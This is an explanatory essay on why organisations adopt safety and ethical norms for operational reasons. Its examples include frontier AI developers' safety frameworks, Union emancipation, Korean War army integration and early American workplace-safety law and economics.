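# Why organisations adopt safety and ethical norms when these serve operational ends

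## What it means to adopt a norm for operational reasons

Organisations often adopt safety rules, or extend rights to people who lacked them, because doing so serves another goal. An army short of soldiers may admit a group it used to turn away, and a factory may guard its machines because injured workers cost it money. Chemical companies have an incentive to promise more than the law requires if they think legislators will then leave the law unchanged. These cases all raise the question of whether an organisation will keep the norm once it no longer serves that goal.

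Suppose a steelworks fits guards to its rolling mills when every crushed hand means a lawsuit and a week of lost output. Ten years later the courts have turned against injured workers, the lawsuits have stopped, and a new line would run faster without guards. Even if the owners only ever wanted fewer lawsuits, the guards could easily stay after that reason has gone. By then the foremen may think that only a bad firm runs an unguarded mill, a statute may require the guards, or nobody may have bothered to recalculate whether they are worth keeping.

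### Norms, ends and motives

A norm is a shared standard of how an organisation ought to act, whether or not the law requires it. The usual academic definition comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which is about states and defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The paper distinguishes norms from other rules by their "oughtness". People who share a norm disapprove of those who break it. *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, splits the definition into a sense of oughtness, a defined actor and a specific action that others expect of that actor, and adds that a particular society must share the norm. In the steelworks case, the actor is the mill owner, the action is guarding the machines, and the oughtness lies in what others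 in the trade think of an owner who doesn't.

On this definition, a company's in-house rule is a policy, and it becomes a norm only when other people come to expect the same conduct of similar companies. A statute can likewise exist without anyone sharing the judgement behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, complained that policy discussions and media coverage often use the word "norm" for instruments that are not norms. A norm doesn't have to be a moral one. E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* quotes the political scientist Audie Klotz on the functional origins of some shared standards. Norms can also be bad. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery depended on a widespread belief that it was appropriate.

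An operational end is what an organisation exists to do, or what it needs in order to do it, such as winning a war, producing steel or selling a product. Instrumental adoption means taking up a norm because it serves an operational end, while principled adoption means taking it up because the people in charge believe it is right, even if this puts the organisation at a disadvantage. Owners may adopt a norm instrumentally for different reasons, any of which could lapse: to have fewer stoppages, pay less in damages, earn a good reputation with customers or avoid trouble with inspectors.

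The distinction between adopting a norm for operational reasons and adopting it for ethical ones is less clear when the organisation's purposes include what the norm protects. A hospital that reduces infections both serves its operational end and does right by its patients, and there may be no answer to which of these motivated it until the two conflict.

### Announcing, carrying out, achieving

People who argue about whether an organisation has "adopted" a safety norm often mean different things by the word. They may mean that a steelworks has announced that it guards its machines, that it has fitted the guards and keeps them on, or that injuries have fallen. Injuries may not fall even when the guards stay on, perhaps because most of them happened at the furnace and the guards are on the rolling mill. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish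 two gaps. Decoupling, in its usual sense, is a gap between the policy an organisation announces and what it does. Means-ends decoupling is a gap between a policy that people carry out faithfully and the goal it was supposed to reach. They argue that the familiar picture of the hypocritical organisation has drawn attention away from the second gap, which they consider more common and more consequential.

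When an organisation adopts a norm for operational reasons, how fully it must put the norm into practice depends on what it wants. A mill owner who pays for every injury needs injuries to fall, so he gains nothing from announcing a safety policy and little from installing guards that don't work. An owner who wants the approval of people who never visit the mill may get everything he wants from the announcement. A safety programme can therefore be thoroughly effective even if the owner adopted it only for the money, and useless even if he was sincere.

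A company may also follow a careful practice without writing a policy about it, which leaves it free to stop without being seen to break a promise.

### Two logics of action

The standard terms for this difference in motives come from James March and Johan Olsen. *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) describes a logic of consequences and a logic of appropriateness. Someone who follows the logic of consequences compares options by their likely results for his own or his group's objectives, knowing that everyone else is doing the same. Someone who follows the logic of appropriateness works out what kind of situation he is in, what his role is, and what that role obliges him to do. *The logic of appropriateness*, by Olsen and March, adds that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

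The distinction between instrumental and principled adoption only loosely matches the one between acting on consequences and acting on appropriateness. An owner who cares about his workers for their own sake, and who counts the hands saved per pound spent, is calculating consequences to serve a principle. A foreman who checks the guards every morning because that is what foremen do may have no moral view about it. His case bears on the opening question because his habit depends on neither the lawsuits nor anyone's conscience.

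March and Olsen think that any particular action probably involves elements of both logics, and they set out four accounts of how the two relate:

- The clearer logic wins. Where an owner can price an accident but has no settled idea of what a decent employer owes, the price decides; where the duty is plain and the costs are guesswork, the duty does.
- One logic settles the large decision and the other fills in the details. Scholars disagree about which does which.
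- Either logic is a special case of the other. A rule is then just a stored-up calculation, or else calculating is simply the rule that businesspeople follow.
- The mix changes with experience. People enter a relationship for instrumental reasons, develop rules and identities as they go, and hand these on to successors who never did the original sums.

The developmental account is the one under which the guards would stay on the rolling mill. If it is right, instrumental action tends to limit itself over time while rule-following reinforces itself, so a norm adopted to save money could survive after it stops doing so. March and Olsen suggest that action might develop this way, but they have not measured it.

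In *Elaborating the "New Institutionalism"*, March and Olsen (2005) also describe a disagreement about how closely institutions follow changes in their circumstances. Some scholars think competition eliminates actors whose practices no longer suit their surroundings, so the guards should go soon after they stop being useful. Others see long lags, several possible stable outcomes and a large role for chance. March and Olsen lean towards the second view. They argue that nobody can change an institution's rules arbitrarily, because insiders defend it, outsiders validate it and its history is written into its routines. But they are writing about political institutions, and a steelworks whose rivals undercut it every quarter may be much less able to keep a practice that no longer benefits it.

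### Why motive is hard to read

Leaders' statements at the time are an unreliable guide to why an organisation adopted a norm, because leaders choose their arguments to suit their listeners. A safety manager who can't bear to see another worker lose a hand may make a purely financial case for machine guards to her board. A large firm that can afford guards when its smaller rivals can't may campaign for a law requiring them to gain an advantage, while arguing that the law would save workers' lives. Someone who later took both arguments at face value would wrongly conclude that the manager wanted to save money and the firm wanted to protect workers.

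Written records probably overstate the role of operational reasons in decisions to adopt norms. March and Olsen observe that explanations in terms of consequences are easy to construct for almost any past event, and that political actors find them familiar and acceptable. If company boards are similar, they will often have documented principled decisions as business cases. But appropriateness is no easier to establish. *Bringing the Logic of Appropriateness into the Lab* (2021) reports that research on that logic has mostly clarified the concept and explained behaviour after the fact. An explanation fitted to a past event is weak evidence for either logic if nothing could have shown it to be wrong.

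Finnemore and Sikkink concede that evidence of norms, like evidence of most other motives, can only be indirect, but they say norms do leave such evidence because they prompt people to justify themselves. Their example is the United States' explanation of why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in Korea. They argue that without an emerging norm against mines, the United States would have had nothing to explain. The explanation does seem to show that the norm existed and that officials knew of it, but not whether those officials thought mines were wrong or merely expected criticism.

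Even with better archives, it would still be difficult to identify an organisation's motive, because its members can back the same rule for different reasons. The finance director may want the savings, while the foreman wants to protect the men on his shift. Some members will also plan rationally to advance a principle by changing what others want and regard as proper, which Finnemore and Sikkink call "strategic social construction". The steelworks' supposed motive may therefore be only that of the faction that won the vote.

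### Four observable tests

An organisation's actions are easier to check than its leaders' feelings. Instrumental and principled adopters should differ in four ways that are observable, at least in theory.

Timing is the easiest evidence to establish. Mill owners who fitted guards in the months after a court started awarding large damages, or just before a legislature voted on a guarding law, are more likely to have acted for operational reasons than owners who fitted them years earlier, when injuries cost them little. But the same event often changes both costs and consciences. A terrible accident leads to lawsuits, and it also makes owners realise what an unguarded mill does to a person.

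A related test is which firms adopt a norm first. If the norm serves operational ends, the firms with the most to gain should lead, such as those with the most dangerous machines or the most exposed reputations. Early adoption by firms that stand to lose from the norm is harder to explain without appealing to principle. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that different logics dominate at different stages of a norm's life, and that once a critical mass of actors agrees on a norm, agreement can tip and spread widely. A firm that joins after this tipping point may be doing little more than following other firms.

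How an organisation behaves when nobody is watching is a good test of whether it adopted a norm only for approval, but does little to show whether it was motivated by thrift or conscience. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, note that an organisation which wins approval for a policy it does not follow depends on outsiders' good faith, and so must avoid close inspection or try to control it. Reluctance to admit inspectors is therefore some evidence that an organisation is not following its policy, though companies also have ordinary trade secrets to protect. Good conduct in private is weak evidence of conscience, because an owner whose machine guards save him money will keep them on during the night shift too.

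An owner's conduct when the cost rises is the most informative of the four, because only it can distinguish a thrifty owner from a conscientious one. Both keep the guards while they pay for themselves, but when the faster line arrives, the thrifty owner has a reason to remove them. Even so, an owner who keeps them may be acting under a law, a union contract or pressure from a safety department that would fight the change. Arrangements like these, which make a norm hard to abandon, are called lock-ins, and they can keep even a purely instrumental adopter following the norm. Removing the guards does not prove that the owner never held the principle, since people abandon sincere commitments when keeping them becomes too expensive. The test also cannot yet be applied to a norm that has never become expensive.

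### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

The same question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their main safety instrument is the safety framework, a published policy, sometimes called a "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards must follow. A framework typically names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company commits to protecting a model against theft and restricting what users can do with it if tests show it approaching the threshold. Many frameworks also commit the company to halting deployment or development if those safeguards fall short. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September.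 At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published them by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve frameworks described restrictions on deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

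Timing is already a difficult test of motive to apply to these documents. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links a later round of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. But the models were also becoming more capable over the same period, which would give a principled developer a reason to write more. California's SB 53 also requires major developers to publish a framework and follow it, but does not specify the standards or methods it must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Outsiders can therefore no longer infer much about the motive of a company under that law from the existence of its framework, though they might still learn something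 from its content.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. Because they scored documents rather than behaviour, a low score does not show that a company acts carelessly. Revisions are at least publicly visible, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, starting in September 2023. A company that loosens a commitment may have learned that the old safeguard was pointless or found it too expensive. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell which without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

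## Rights extended because an army needed soldiers

During the Civil War and again during the Korean War, the United States extended rights to Black Americans partly because its army was short of men. Campaigners had condemned slavery and segregation on moral grounds for decades, but the officials who acted gave military reasons.

Derrick Bell, a law professor and civil rights lawyer, gave the best-known account of why reform might have to wait for reasons like these. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), he asked why the Supreme Court ended the legal segregation of public schools in 1954, after Black litigants had challenged it for a hundred years. His principle of "interest convergence" holds that policymakers accommodate Black people's interest in equality only when it converges with the interests of whites, and refuse remedies that threaten the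 social standing of middle- and upper-class whites. He argued that desegregation in 1954 helped the United States compete with communist countries for influence in the developing world, reassured Black veterans who had come home to discrimination and violence, and removed an obstacle to industry in the South. Bell accepted that some whites opposed segregation simply because it was wrong, but he thought there were too few of them to bring about the reform, just as there had been too few to abolish slavery.

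Bell applied the thesis to the Emancipation Proclamation in a later lecture, *Brown v. Board of Education* (2004), and added that policymakers abandon a reform once it threatens the superior status of whites.

The thesis is hard to test as stated, because Bell allows that racial justice, "or its appearance", may sometimes be one of the interests that policymakers care about, and almost any reform would then fit. It becomes testable if "interest" means something an observer could have identified beforehand, such as a general's shortage of soldiers. Reform should then come when the need appears, extend about as far as the need requires, and be in danger when the need passes.

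### From "contraband" to the Emancipation Proclamation

The Union did not go to war in 1861 to end slavery, but people escaping slavery forced the first change in its policy. In May 1861, three enslaved men whom the Confederates had put to work on an artillery position fled to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Their owner, a Confederate colonel, sent an officer to demand them back under the Fugitive Slave Act. General Benjamin Butler refused. He reasoned that Virginians could not rely on the Union's laws because Virginia claimed to have left the Union, and that an army may seize property its enemy uses to fight, known as contraband of war. His argument still treated the men as property, but it kept them from being returned to their owner, and thousands of others followed them to Union lines.

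Congress widened the rule in two steps. The First Confiscation Act, of August 1861, ended an owner's claim to anyone he had put to work for the Confederate forces, without clearly declaring that person free. The Second, of July 1862, declared that slaves who came under Union control were free if their owners were in rebellion, whatever work the slaves had been doing. Under both laws, a person's freedom depended on what the owner had done in the war.

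In *Preliminary Emancipation Proclamation, September 22, 1862*, President Lincoln began by stating that the object of the war was still to restore the relation between the Union and the states. He then gave the states in rebellion a hundred days to return before he declared their slaves free. A state could show that it was no longer in rebellion by sending members to Congress from an election in which most of its qualified voters had taken part. If every Confederate state had accepted the offer, the Proclamation would have freed nobody. Lincoln also held out compensation for losses caused by the United States, "including the loss of slaves", in the closing lines of *The Preliminary Emancipation Proclamation 1862*.

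On 1 January 1863 Lincoln, in *Transcript of the Proclamation*, invoked his power as commander-in-chief and called emancipation "a fit and necessary war measure for suppressing said rebellion". He named ten states but exempted thirteen Louisiana parishes, including New Orleans, along with the forty-eight counties that were becoming West Virginia and seven other Virginia counties. These places were to stay "precisely as if this proclamation were not issued". He omitted Tennessee, much of which the Union army already held, and the four slave states that had never seceded.

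These exemptions follow from the legal basis Lincoln chose, though they make little sense if the aim was to free as many people as possible. The Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum's *The Emancipation Proclamation* explains that opponents of slavery had long believed that only an act of Congress or a constitutional amendment could end it. Lincoln claimed that the rebellion gave him the power, so he could not use it where nobody was rebelling. The exemptions also let him avoid a quarrel with slaveholders in the loyal border states. A short history from Grand Forks Air Force Base attributes his earlier reluctance to arm Black men to the fear that it would push those states towards the Confederacy.

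By 1863 the Union needed more men. The Emancipation Proclamation opened the army and navy to freed people "of suitable condition", initially to garrison forts and crew ships. Almost 200,000 Black soldiers and sailors had served by the end of the war, according to the National Archives' page *Emancipation Proclamation*. Bell gives more than 200,000 for the army alone, which is probably too high. He names recruitment as one of three advantages that motivated Lincoln, along with disrupting the Confederate workforce and keeping Britain and France from joining the Confederate side.

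Bell also claims, too strongly, that the Proclamation legally freed no slaves, because it covered only territory that the Confederacy still controlled. Union troops already held parts of the South Carolina coast, which Lincoln had not exempted. Bell is right that most of the people the Proclamation covered were beyond the Union's reach on the day Lincoln signed it. They became free in practice as the army advanced or as they escaped to it.

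In the final paragraph of the Proclamation, Lincoln called emancipation "sincerely believed to be an act of justice" and also justified it by military necessity. Bell instead cites a letter in which Lincoln promised the publisher Horace Greeley to free all, some or none of the slaves, depending on what would best help save the Union. But Lincoln wrote that letter in August 1862, a month after showing his cabinet a draft of the Proclamation, and he may well have been preparing a sceptical northern public for something he had already decided to do. Bell also reports that the backlash badly hurt Lincoln's party in the 1862 midterm elections, so emancipation served the army's interests better than the Republicans' immediate ones.

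### Why a war measure needed an amendment

The abolitionist Lydia Maria Child called the Proclamation "merely a war-measure", according to Duke University Libraries' *The Emancipation Proclamation (1863)*. She was objecting that the text made no moral argument against slavery, but relying on war powers was also a legal weakness. The National Constitution Center notes that people did not agree that a president had such powers, so a court might later have ruled the Proclamation invalid. Even a valid war power might end with the war. The Proclamation also freed people only in certain places and did not make slavery illegal anywhere. Owners in Kentucky could keep their slaves, and a southern state might have tried to re-establish slavery after rejoining the Union.

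Lincoln acknowledged these problems on 1 February 1865, the day after the House of Representatives approved the Thirteenth Amendment. He told a crowd at the White House that people might question the Proclamation's legal validity, or argue that it did nothing for those who had not reached Union lines or for children born later. The amendment removed these doubts by banning slavery throughout the country, except as a punishment for crime. The states ratified it that December.

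Bell explains this too, saying that Republicans adopted the post-war amendments on the understanding that these would keep them in control of the federal government. That is plausible for the later amendments on citizenship and voting, which created Republican voters, but less convincing for the ban on slavery, which gave nobody a vote. A shortage of soldiers cannot explain much of the ban either, since Congress passed it when the Union was close to victory. It explains especially little about why Congress freed people in states that had never rebelled.

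Later events partly support Bell's warning about reversal. After the disputed election of 1876, a political compromise withdrew federal troops from the South. Black southerners who had relied on their protection lost property and lives, and states later segregated them by law. But the states could not bring back slavery, because a political compromise could not undo the amendment. Rights that depended on continuing federal enforcement were much easier to take away.

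### Integration ordered and put off

On 26 July 1948 President Truman signed Executive Order 9981, which declared a policy of equal treatment and opportunity in the armed services. Civil rights groups had been pressing him to act. That spring the labour leader A. Philip Randolph had told a Senate committee that he would urge young men to refuse service in a segregated army. The order did not mention segregation or set a deadline, but it created a committee, under the lawyer Charles Fahy, to examine how the services treated Black personnel. *The Army Integrates*, a chapter of Morris MacGregor's official history of integration in the armed forces, reports that 98 per cent of the Army's Black soldiers still served in segregated units in April 1951.

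The military had ignored policies on race before. The *Military Integration Timeline*, a summary of MacGregor's book, records that the Army and Navy adopted policies of integration and equal rights in 1946 but did not widely enforce them. Until the Korean War, this gap between policy and practice was decoupling in its usual sense.

The Army defended segregation on grounds of military efficiency. Its planners judged Black soldiers by the record of segregated units in the Second World War and expected mixed units to cause unrest. In September 1949 the Secretary of the Army, Gordon Gray, appointed a board of senior officers under Lieutenant General Stephen Chamberlin to review the policy. The board sat for four months and consulted more than sixty senior officials and about 280 officers and men. It recommended keeping both segregation and the quota that limited Black soldiers to 10 per cent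 of the Army. It argued that mixed units would make white soldiers resentful and so less effective in combat.

The Fahy Committee also wanted an efficient army, but it argued that segregation wasted manpower. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, had seen integrated platoons fight well in Europe and wondered why integration shouldn't extend further. The goal of winning wars did not settle the policy, because officers who shared that goal disagreed about how to achieve it. MacGregor adds that the efficiency argument for segregation was a useful way to rationalise prejudice and habit.

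The Fahy Committee did win one concession when the Army dropped the 10 per cent quota in April 1950, two months before the Korean War began.

### How Korea used up the alternatives

The Army doubled in size within five months of the outbreak of the Korean War. Black men made up 8.2 per cent of first-time enlistments in March 1950 and 25.2 per cent in August. They had their own reasons to join. The American Legion (2023) describes the military after the Second World War, though segregated, as a source of economic opportunity and a refuge from the worst of Jim Crow segregation in the South. One veteran from South Carolina recalled volunteering because he couldn't afford college.

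By April 1951 some Black units had 60 per cent more men than authorised, while casualties had left white units in Korea short. The simplest solution was to move the surplus men into the white units, but staff officers in Washington tried to avoid this. General Mark Clark wanted to restore the quota on Black enlistment, but the Secretary of Defense had already accepted equal enlistment standards for all the services, which left the Army no excuse for a special limit of its own. Major General Anthony McAuliffe, the personnel chief, wanted to create more Black units. The operations staff objected that the budget would not cover them and that policy forbade new units whose only purpose was to absorb Black recruits. Unable to agree, the staff sent the men overseas and left the commanders there to find places for them.

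Commanders in Korea were already integrating their units. In August 1950 the 9th Infantry Regiment assigned two Black officers and eighty-nine Black enlisted men to white battalions that badly needed replacements. By December Black soldiers made up about 11 per cent of the regiment, close to their share of the national population. By May 1951 about 61 per cent of the Eighth Army's infantry companies were at least partly integrated, although Washington had not yet authorised integration there.

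Training camps in the United States also integrated, although they faced no fighting. Their commanders could not predict whether the next train would bring mostly Black or mostly white draftees, so segregated units left some instructors idle and others overworked. The commander of Fort Jackson in South Carolina called sorting the new arrivals by race "ridiculous". All nine training divisions had integrated by March 1951, with no reported racial incidents.

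The 24th Infantry, a Black regiment, performed poorly in the summer of 1950. In September its division commander, Major General William Kean, asked the Army to remove it from combat and spread its men among other units. An inspector later found that 62 per cent of its soldiers had scored in the two lowest categories of the Army's classification test, compared with 41 and 46 per cent in the division's white regiments. The Army had also failed to give the regiment the extra officers that Army policy recommended for such a unit. Thurgood Marshall, then a lawyer for the civil rights organisation NAACP, investigated the courts-martial of men from the regiment and found that the atmosphere had made justice impossible. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Black Soldier, White Army* later attributed what happened to the regiment partly to long-standing injustices against Black soldiers. At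 the time, many staff officers in Washington took its record as evidence that Black men fought badly. Commanders in Korea, who also saw Black soldiers fighting well in mixed companies, tended to blame segregation.

General Matthew Ridgway took charge of the Far East Command in April 1951. On 14 May he asked for authority to abolish segregation there, starting with the 24th Infantry, then the other combat units and finally the service units. He based the request on combat effectiveness and proposed capping Black soldiers at 12 per cent of any unit. He also objected to segregation on moral grounds, calling it "both un-American and un-Christian". Washington approved his plan on 1 July.

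### Project CLEAR

In March 1951 the Army had asked the Operations Research Office, its contractor at Johns Hopkins University, to study how best to use Black soldiers. The study was code-named Project CLEAR. According to Digital History, the researchers surveyed troops extensively and analysed combat performance in Korea. They also reviewed the Army's existing data. A separate team of Army manpower experts gathered combat commanders' views, and both groups submitted preliminary reports in July.

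The Johns Hopkins team found that large Black units were on average less reliable than large white ones, while small Black units varied widely. But individual Black soldiers in integrated units performed about as well as white soldiers. Integration raised Black soldiers' morale and did not lower that of white soldiers, whose attitudes usually became more favourable after serving in a mixed unit. The researchers also noticed that white officers in charge of Black units tended to attribute their problems to race, whereas those in charge of integrated units saw theirs as ordinary military problems. The Army's own team reported that combat commanders "almost unanimously" favoured integration.

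Commanders had placed men wherever they had gaps, not as part of a controlled experiment. The 24th Infantry, for example, differed from white regiments in its test scores and the quality of its replacements as well as in race, so comparing large Black and white units cannot isolate the effect of segregation. The finding about individual soldiers is better evidence against the Chamberlin Board's position, though it would overstate the benefits of integration if commanders had sent their better men to the mixed units.

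The study did not cause the decision to integrate in Korea, because Collins heard its conclusions on 23 July, three weeks after Ridgway had received his approval. The study and the decision seemed connected because the Army announced the new policy on 26 July. MacGregor thinks that the study mattered later, when it helped to persuade traditionalists that the whole Army should integrate. It also protected the Army's leaders from the charge that they had made a political and social decision rather than a military one. He points out that its conclusion practically repeated the Army's own surveys of mixed units in Europe at the end of the Second World War. The Army had therefore had evidence for six years that integration worked, without acting on it.

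### How quickly and how far the Army integrated

Once it had official approval, integration in Korea moved quickly. The Eighth Army had integrated about 75 per cent of its infantry units by the end of October 1951 and the last of its other units by May 1952. In December 1951 Collins told all major commanders to prepare their own integration plans.

Most commanders in Europe did not want to integrate their units. Eli Ginzberg, a social scientist whom the Army sent to brief them, found that few had heard of the results in Korea, and those who learned of them called integration impractical in Europe. Collins rejected their proposal to keep segregated service units and had them begin integrating in April 1952. Some of the same officials later praised the programme as one of their main achievements. By October 1953, 95 per cent of the Army's Black soldiers served in integrated units, and the last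 major Black unit, an engineer battalion in Europe, closed in November 1954. The war had ended in July 1953, so the Army finished integrating more than a year after the fighting stopped, contrary to Bell's prediction of reversal.

The terms of integration closely followed military convenience. Ridgway worked under limits on the share of Black soldiers in each unit, and the Army in Europe at one stage set limits of 12 per cent for infantry and armour, 15 per cent for artillery and combat engineers, and 17.5 per cent for everything else. When more Black soldiers arrived than this allowed, commanders repeatedly raised the limits. The limits were meant to spread Black soldiers thinly enough to avoid the friction commanders feared, and had little to do with equality. Project CLEAR recommended 15 Black soldiers to every 85 white ones. The Army showed less interest in integrating social life. A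 1953 survey found that enlisted men's dances on southern bases were usually still segregated, because commanders worried about antagonising nearby towns.

### Who made the option available

In the 2004 lecture, Bell compares Black people's role in these decisions to that of outsiders who happen to benefit from a contract between two other parties and have no claim if those parties change their minds. He says protests and lawsuits may influence racial policy but seldom determine it.

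Abolitionists had campaigned for decades before 1863, and Black soldiers and their supporters had long opposed segregation in the Army. Neither campaign achieved its aim until commanders ran short of men, which suggests that moral argument alone was not enough.

But a shortage of men doesn't explain why the government chose to respond with emancipation or integration. The Confederacy was also badly short of soldiers. It forced enslaved people to labour for its army, and when it finally agreed to enlist Black soldiers in March 1865, its Congress did not promise them freedom. The Union responded differently in part because escaped people were already arriving at its camps and abolitionists had made emancipation a serious political proposal. Bell's notes also list precedents for emancipation in northern states that had ended slavery by constitution, court ruling or gradual law, starting with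 Vermont in 1777. And recruiting freedmen could work only if they were willing to fight.

Something similar happened in Korea. If the 10 per cent quota had still been in place in 1950, the Army could have turned away many of the Black volunteers who overfilled its segregated units. But activists had pressed Truman for an order, which led to the Fahy Committee, and the committee had got rid of the quota before the war. So many Black recruits then signed up that segregation became unworkable. The political pressure continued during the final discussions in June 1951, when Assistant Secretary of Defense Anna Rosenberg supported Ridgway's plan and warned that Congress might impose something more drastic if the Army could not show progress.

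Bell could reply that the pressure only changed white policymakers' interests, and that they still acted on those interests. That may be true, but it makes his image of the lucky bystander misleading, because a campaign can determine which policy policymakers will find useful in a crisis by removing the alternatives beforehand.

The military argument also helped people who already favoured reform. In early 1952 an official told Richard Russell, the senator from Georgia who chaired the Armed Services Committee, that the Army would integrate for military efficiency. Russell answered that he would neither help nor hinder it, and Congress raised no public protest. Russell might have been less accommodating if the Army had called integration a matter of racial justice. Ridgway believed integration was both just and efficient, but his formal request relied on efficiency.

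## Workplace safety adopted when accidents became costly

If a machine crushed a worker's hand in an American factory or mine in 1900, his employer usually owed him little or nothing. Over the next two decades, courts and legislatures made accidents much more expensive for employers, and many large firms began working to improve safety. Because states changed their laws in different years, economists can compare workplace deaths under the old and new rules.

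### Why accidents were cheap

An injured worker had to show that his employer had been negligent, meaning that the employer had failed to take due care. Even then, the employer could escape liability through one of three common-law defences, which the economic historian Price Fishback sets out:

- Assumption of risk: the worker knew about the danger when he took the job.
- The fellow-servant rule: another worker caused the accident.
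- Contributory negligence: the injured man's own carelessness helped to cause it.

*The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how the first defence worked in Washington State. A worker who reported that his machine had no guard, then went back to it on his employer's orders, could lose his injury claim because he had known about the danger.

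Employers settled most claims out of court. About half the families who lost someone in a fatal accident received compensation, and those who did got about a year's income on average. A death therefore cost an employer, on average, roughly half a year's income.

The economist Mark Aldrich argues in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that American industry developed its methods with little regard to safety because accidents cost so little. Between 1900 and 1904, 3.53 of every thousand American bituminous coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.28 per thousand British miners. In 1901 the death rates for train crews were 7.35 per thousand in the United States and 2.21 in Britain. American steelworkers suffered 44.1 injuries per million hours worked in 1910–13, or about one every seven and a half years for a man who worked 3,000 hours a year.

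Weak liability was only part of the reason American mines and railways were more dangerous than British ones. British coal was deep and expensive, so owners there recovered nearly all of it and held up the roof with waste rock. American owners had plenty of coal near the surface, so they left pillars of it standing and put their men to work in separate rooms, where supervisors could not easily watch them. American railways mostly hauled freight, and their crews had to step between moving cars to couple them. Aldrich's *Safety First* also blames careless work practices.

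Thirteen states already required machine guards by 1890, according to the Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*. But most of the commissions meant to oversee factories had too few staff and too little power, according to Aldrich, so owners could usually ignore them.

Some safety equipment paid for itself regardless of what accidents cost. In the late 1880s the railways began fitting freight cars with air brakes and automatic couplers, which made the trains more productive as well as safer. Congress required the equipment in 1893. Deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 per thousand American trainmen in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. The productivity gains and the law both played a part, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

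### When a precaution pays

An employer who cares only about money will take a precaution if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where C is the yearly cost of the precaution, p₀ is the yearly probability of an accident without it, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is what the employer loses when an accident happens. L includes payments to the worker, legal fees, broken machinery, lost output and the cost of training a replacement. It leaves out any pain and lost wages that the worker bears himself.

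Suppose, using invented figures, that a guard costs a machine shop $90 a year and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

| | Before compensation | After compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment to an injured worker | $400 | $1,600 |
| Stoppage, damage and retraining | $100 | $100 |
| Employer's loss per accident (L) | $500 | $1,700 |
| Yearly saving from the guard (0.08 × L) | $40 | $136 |
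| Yearly cost of the guard | $90 | $90 |
| Net gain to the employer | −$50 | +$46 |

The owner buys the guard only after compensation, although it would have protected his workers just as well before.

The owner may still buy too little safety. If a serious accident costs everyone involved $5,000 in total, including the worker's suffering, the guard is worth $400 a year to them together, but the owner will not pay more than $136 for it.

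Insurance can also remove most of the shop owner's incentive to install the guard. If his insurer charges every small shop the same premium regardless of its safety record, an accident costs him only the $100 of disruption, and the guard saves him $8 a year. Aldrich reports that small companies paid essentially flat premiums, and he thinks the compensation laws therefore had little effect on them.

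Economists have a more basic objection, that liability law might not matter at all. James Chelius explains the argument in *The Control of Industrial Accidents*. If workers know how dangerous each job is and can move freely, they will demand higher wages for the dangerous ones, so an employer already pays for danger through his wage bill. In the example, an accident before compensation leaves the worker with $4,500 in unreimbursed losses. The shop's workers should therefore accept a total of $360 a year less in wages once the guard is in place. Adding the owner's own $40 brings the value of the guard to $400, and he buys it without any change in the law.

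This conclusion assumes that workers know how risks compare between workplaces and that bargaining costs nothing. Chelius himself found no sign in 1967 data that workers were paid extra for risk. If wages only partly reflect danger, making employers liable should still change what they do.

### Why many employers supported compensation

According to Fishback and Kantor, the number of states with laws limiting employers' defences in lawsuits over non-railway accidents rose from seven in 1900 to twenty-three by 1911. State supreme courts heard 154 cases about such accidents in 1900 and 490 in 1911. Aldrich estimates that after Congress passed a similar law for interstate railways, the cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

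Careful employers could still face these costs. In 1905 the Washington Supreme Court reasoned that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked a necessary safeguard. By 1910 the price of liability insurance for a new Washington plant with every safety device had risen from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll.

Under workers' compensation, employers paid a fixed share of wages for any accident arising from work, whoever was at fault, and in exchange workers gave up the right to sue. More than forty states adopted such laws between 1911 and 1921. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a man earning the average wage received $6.67 a week for nearly six years, a total worth about two and a half times his annual earnings. Overall, the share of payroll that went to accident victims rose by 75 to 200 per cent, according to Fishback and Kantor (2000) in *The Economic Impact of the Switch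 to Workers' Compensation*.

Employers had several reasons to support a system that cost more on average. Its payments were predictable, unlike jury awards. They also hoped for less conflict with their workers. Larger firms may have seen an advantage over small rivals, for whom the new costs would be heavier. Many employers had already tried to make the same bargain privately, but it required a statute because the courts would not enforce a contract in which a worker gave up his right to sue before an accident.

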